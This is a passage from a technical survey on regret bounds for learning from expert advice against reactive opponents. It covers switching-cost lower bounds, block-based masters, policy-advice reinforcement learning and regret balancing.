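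Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended such results to choices with more structure. *A Polynomial-Time Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Matroid Semi-Bandit Problems* (2026) combines the perturbed leader with geometric resampling for problems such as choosing a set of links that connects a whole network without loops. The number of possible sets can be enormous, but the learner keeps only one record per link and can build the best set greedily. With d links, it needs at most d resamplings per round on average. The method handles a large class efficiently, but only when the loss of a set is the sum of the losses of its parts, and a list of arbitrary programs has no such structure.

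The worst-case limit would remain even if the learner could test an option without using it. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Avner, Mannor and Shamir, 2012) studies a learner that can use one option and observe another in the same round. Its algorithm observes each option with a probability proportional to the square root of the probability of using it. For example, if it uses one option in 99% of rounds and another in 1%, it observes the second in about 9%. This can greatly reduce regret when only a few of many options are good. In the worst case, regret is still of order $\sqrt{nT}$, because the learner has at most $T$ observations with which to distinguish nearly equal options. In a reactive environment, the learner can't separate observation from use, because it has to put an expert in control to see what the expert would achieve.

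### What memory makes unavoidable

Every result so far assumes that the losses in a block are fixed before the master chooses. If the master's previous choice affects the next loss, switching between experts can itself add to the loss, and some of FoE's caution is necessary.

In the simplest case, every switch adds a fixed penalty of 1. Ofer Dekel, Jian Ding, Tomer Koren and Yuval Peres proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2014) that regret of order $T^{2/3}$ is then unavoidable under bandit feedback, up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the losses of two options rise and fall together along a random path, with one option always slightly lower. A learner that stays with one option sees only that option's losses and cannot tell from them whether it has the better one. It can detect the difference only by switching and looking for a small jump in the loss.

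The exponent comes from the same trade-off as in label-efficient prediction, except that the learner is penalized for switches instead of queries. For a million steps, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, whereas $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

A penalty for switching actions is a form of memory, because the loss depends on both the current action and the previous one. The limit therefore applies to policy regret against any class of opponents that includes those imposing this penalty, even if the opponents remember only one step. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir showed that full feedback doesn't always remove the limit.

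FoE's published rate is well above this limit. Its average regret falls as $T^{-1/10}$, which, ignoring constants, is 0.25 after a million steps, compared with 0.01 for $T^{-1/3}$. This leaves the question of whether a master with growing blocks can reach a total regret of $T^{2/3}$ without knowing the length of the game.

Poland's argument for learning from every block suggests that it can. Suppose no expert loses more than $B_t$ in block t, and the best expert needs at most d steps to get back on course after taking over. The largest record is now $B_t/p$, so an expert's probability of leading changes by at most $\eta_tB_t$, and the loss at stake is again at most $B_t$. The expected loss above that of the best expert in an uninterrupted run is then at most

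$$\frac{\ln n}{\eta_T}+n\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_tB_t^2+dT$$

after T blocks, where the last term covers the bad start in each block. If blocks grow as $\sqrt t$ and the learning rate is $\sqrt{\ln n/n}/t$, the total is

$$\bigl(2\sqrt{n\ln n}+d\bigr)\,T.$$

These T blocks contain about $\tfrac23T^{3/2}$ steps, so the regret grows as the number of steps to the power 2/3, which matches the lower bound. For two experts, d = 1 and a million steps, there are about 13,100 blocks, and the last is 114 steps long. The regret bound is then 0.044 per step. Exp3 in fixed batches has almost the same bound, 0.043, but it requires the length of the game in advance.

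This calculation assumes an ideal master that knows the probability of each leader, and neither Poland nor Neu and Bartók state it as a theorem. Using geometric resampling instead should change only the constants. If the calculation holds, a small class of experts doesn't need FoE's forced exploration or its very slowly growing blocks, even against opponents with short memories. The master still has to change experts often enough to compare them, which in the worst case leads to regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

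### From easy bandits to easy opponents

Many reactive environments are easier than the worst case. Tit-for-tat's behaviour is easy to observe, so a good learner should need only a few trials to find out that cooperation brings more reward in the long run. Existing results on such easier cases each cover only part of FoE's problem.

*Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs* (Idan Amir and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm whose regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. If the losses are random and independent and the best option leads by Δ, the regret is only of order $\ln T/\Delta^2$, ignoring constants and the number of options. With a lead of 0.6 and a million steps, that is about 38 instead of 10,000. But the learner in this model sees the loss and the switching cost separately, which a master playing against tit-for-tat can't do. A cooperating expert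 that takes over after a defection earns nothing in its first round, and the master can't tell whether the expert or its predecessor is responsible.

A method for reinforcement learning deals with exactly this confusion. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Alessandro Lazaric and Emma Brunskill (2013), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice*, assume an unknown Markov decision process and a finite list of policies, which play the role of experts. Their algorithm follows the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of average reward. The estimate contains the usual allowance for chance and a second allowance for bad starts,

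$$\frac{HK}{n},$$

where K is the number of times the policy has taken over, n is the number of steps it has controlled, and H is a guess at how much reward a bad starting state can cost. For the cooperating expert against tit-for-tat, H is 3. After five takeovers and 1,000 steps, the allowance is 0.015 per step.

The algorithm keeps a policy in control until that policy has roughly doubled its number of steps or its reward falls clearly short of the estimate. The algorithm therefore rarely switches policies, and it doesn't force exploration at a fixed rate. Regret relative to the best policy's long-run average grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of states. This is consistent with the $T^{2/3}$ limit because the environment follows fixed rules, so its losses can't be varied to hide the difference between policies.

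The guarantee requires that the best policy earn the same long-run average reward from every state. Tit-for-tat meets this condition, but heaven-hell doesn't. Neither does an opponent whose rules change during the game, which is the situation FoE's worst-case design was meant to handle.

Regret balancing chooses among algorithms that are still learning. Aldo Pacchiano and colleagues developed one version in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020). Each algorithm comes with a claimed bound on its own regret, and a master algorithm runs the one whose bound is lowest for the rounds it has run so far. If one algorithm's claimed bound is $\sqrt n$ after it has run for n rounds and another's is $4\sqrt n$, the first gets 16 times as many rounds as the second. The master drops an algorithm if its rewards are too low to be consistent with its claimed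 bound.

This ties the amount of testing to what each algorithm is supposed to achieve, whereas FoE tests experts of equal weight equally often. The proofs assume that rewards are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and, in reinforcement learning, that each episode starts afresh, so one algorithm can't leave the next in a bad position. To use the method with FoE's blocks, one could add the d lost steps per takeover to each claim, as Azar and colleagues do with H. That requires a bound on d or a way to guess it. None of these works proves that the combination keeps a worst-case guarantee against an adaptive opponent.

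If the master simply applies a best-of-both-worlds algorithm to blocks, the argument for its logarithmic guarantee becomes circular. The guarantee requires block losses that are nearly independent of the master's choices. An expert that recovers within d steps meets this condition except for a disturbance of at most d after each switch. If the master switches only a few dozen times, the total disturbance is small and the guarantee should still hold, but the proof that it switches so rarely relies on the guarantee. Opponents like tit-for-tat seem the natural place to look for a way around this circularity, because their d is known and small.

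In 2005, Poland described learning relative to an expert's hypothetical performance as one of the major open problems. Later work has made much progress on it when there are few experts and the opponent's memory is short or fixed. An algorithm that explores little in easy reactive environments, stays safe against adaptive ones and also handles infinitely many experts with unequal weights would need new proofs for all three properties.
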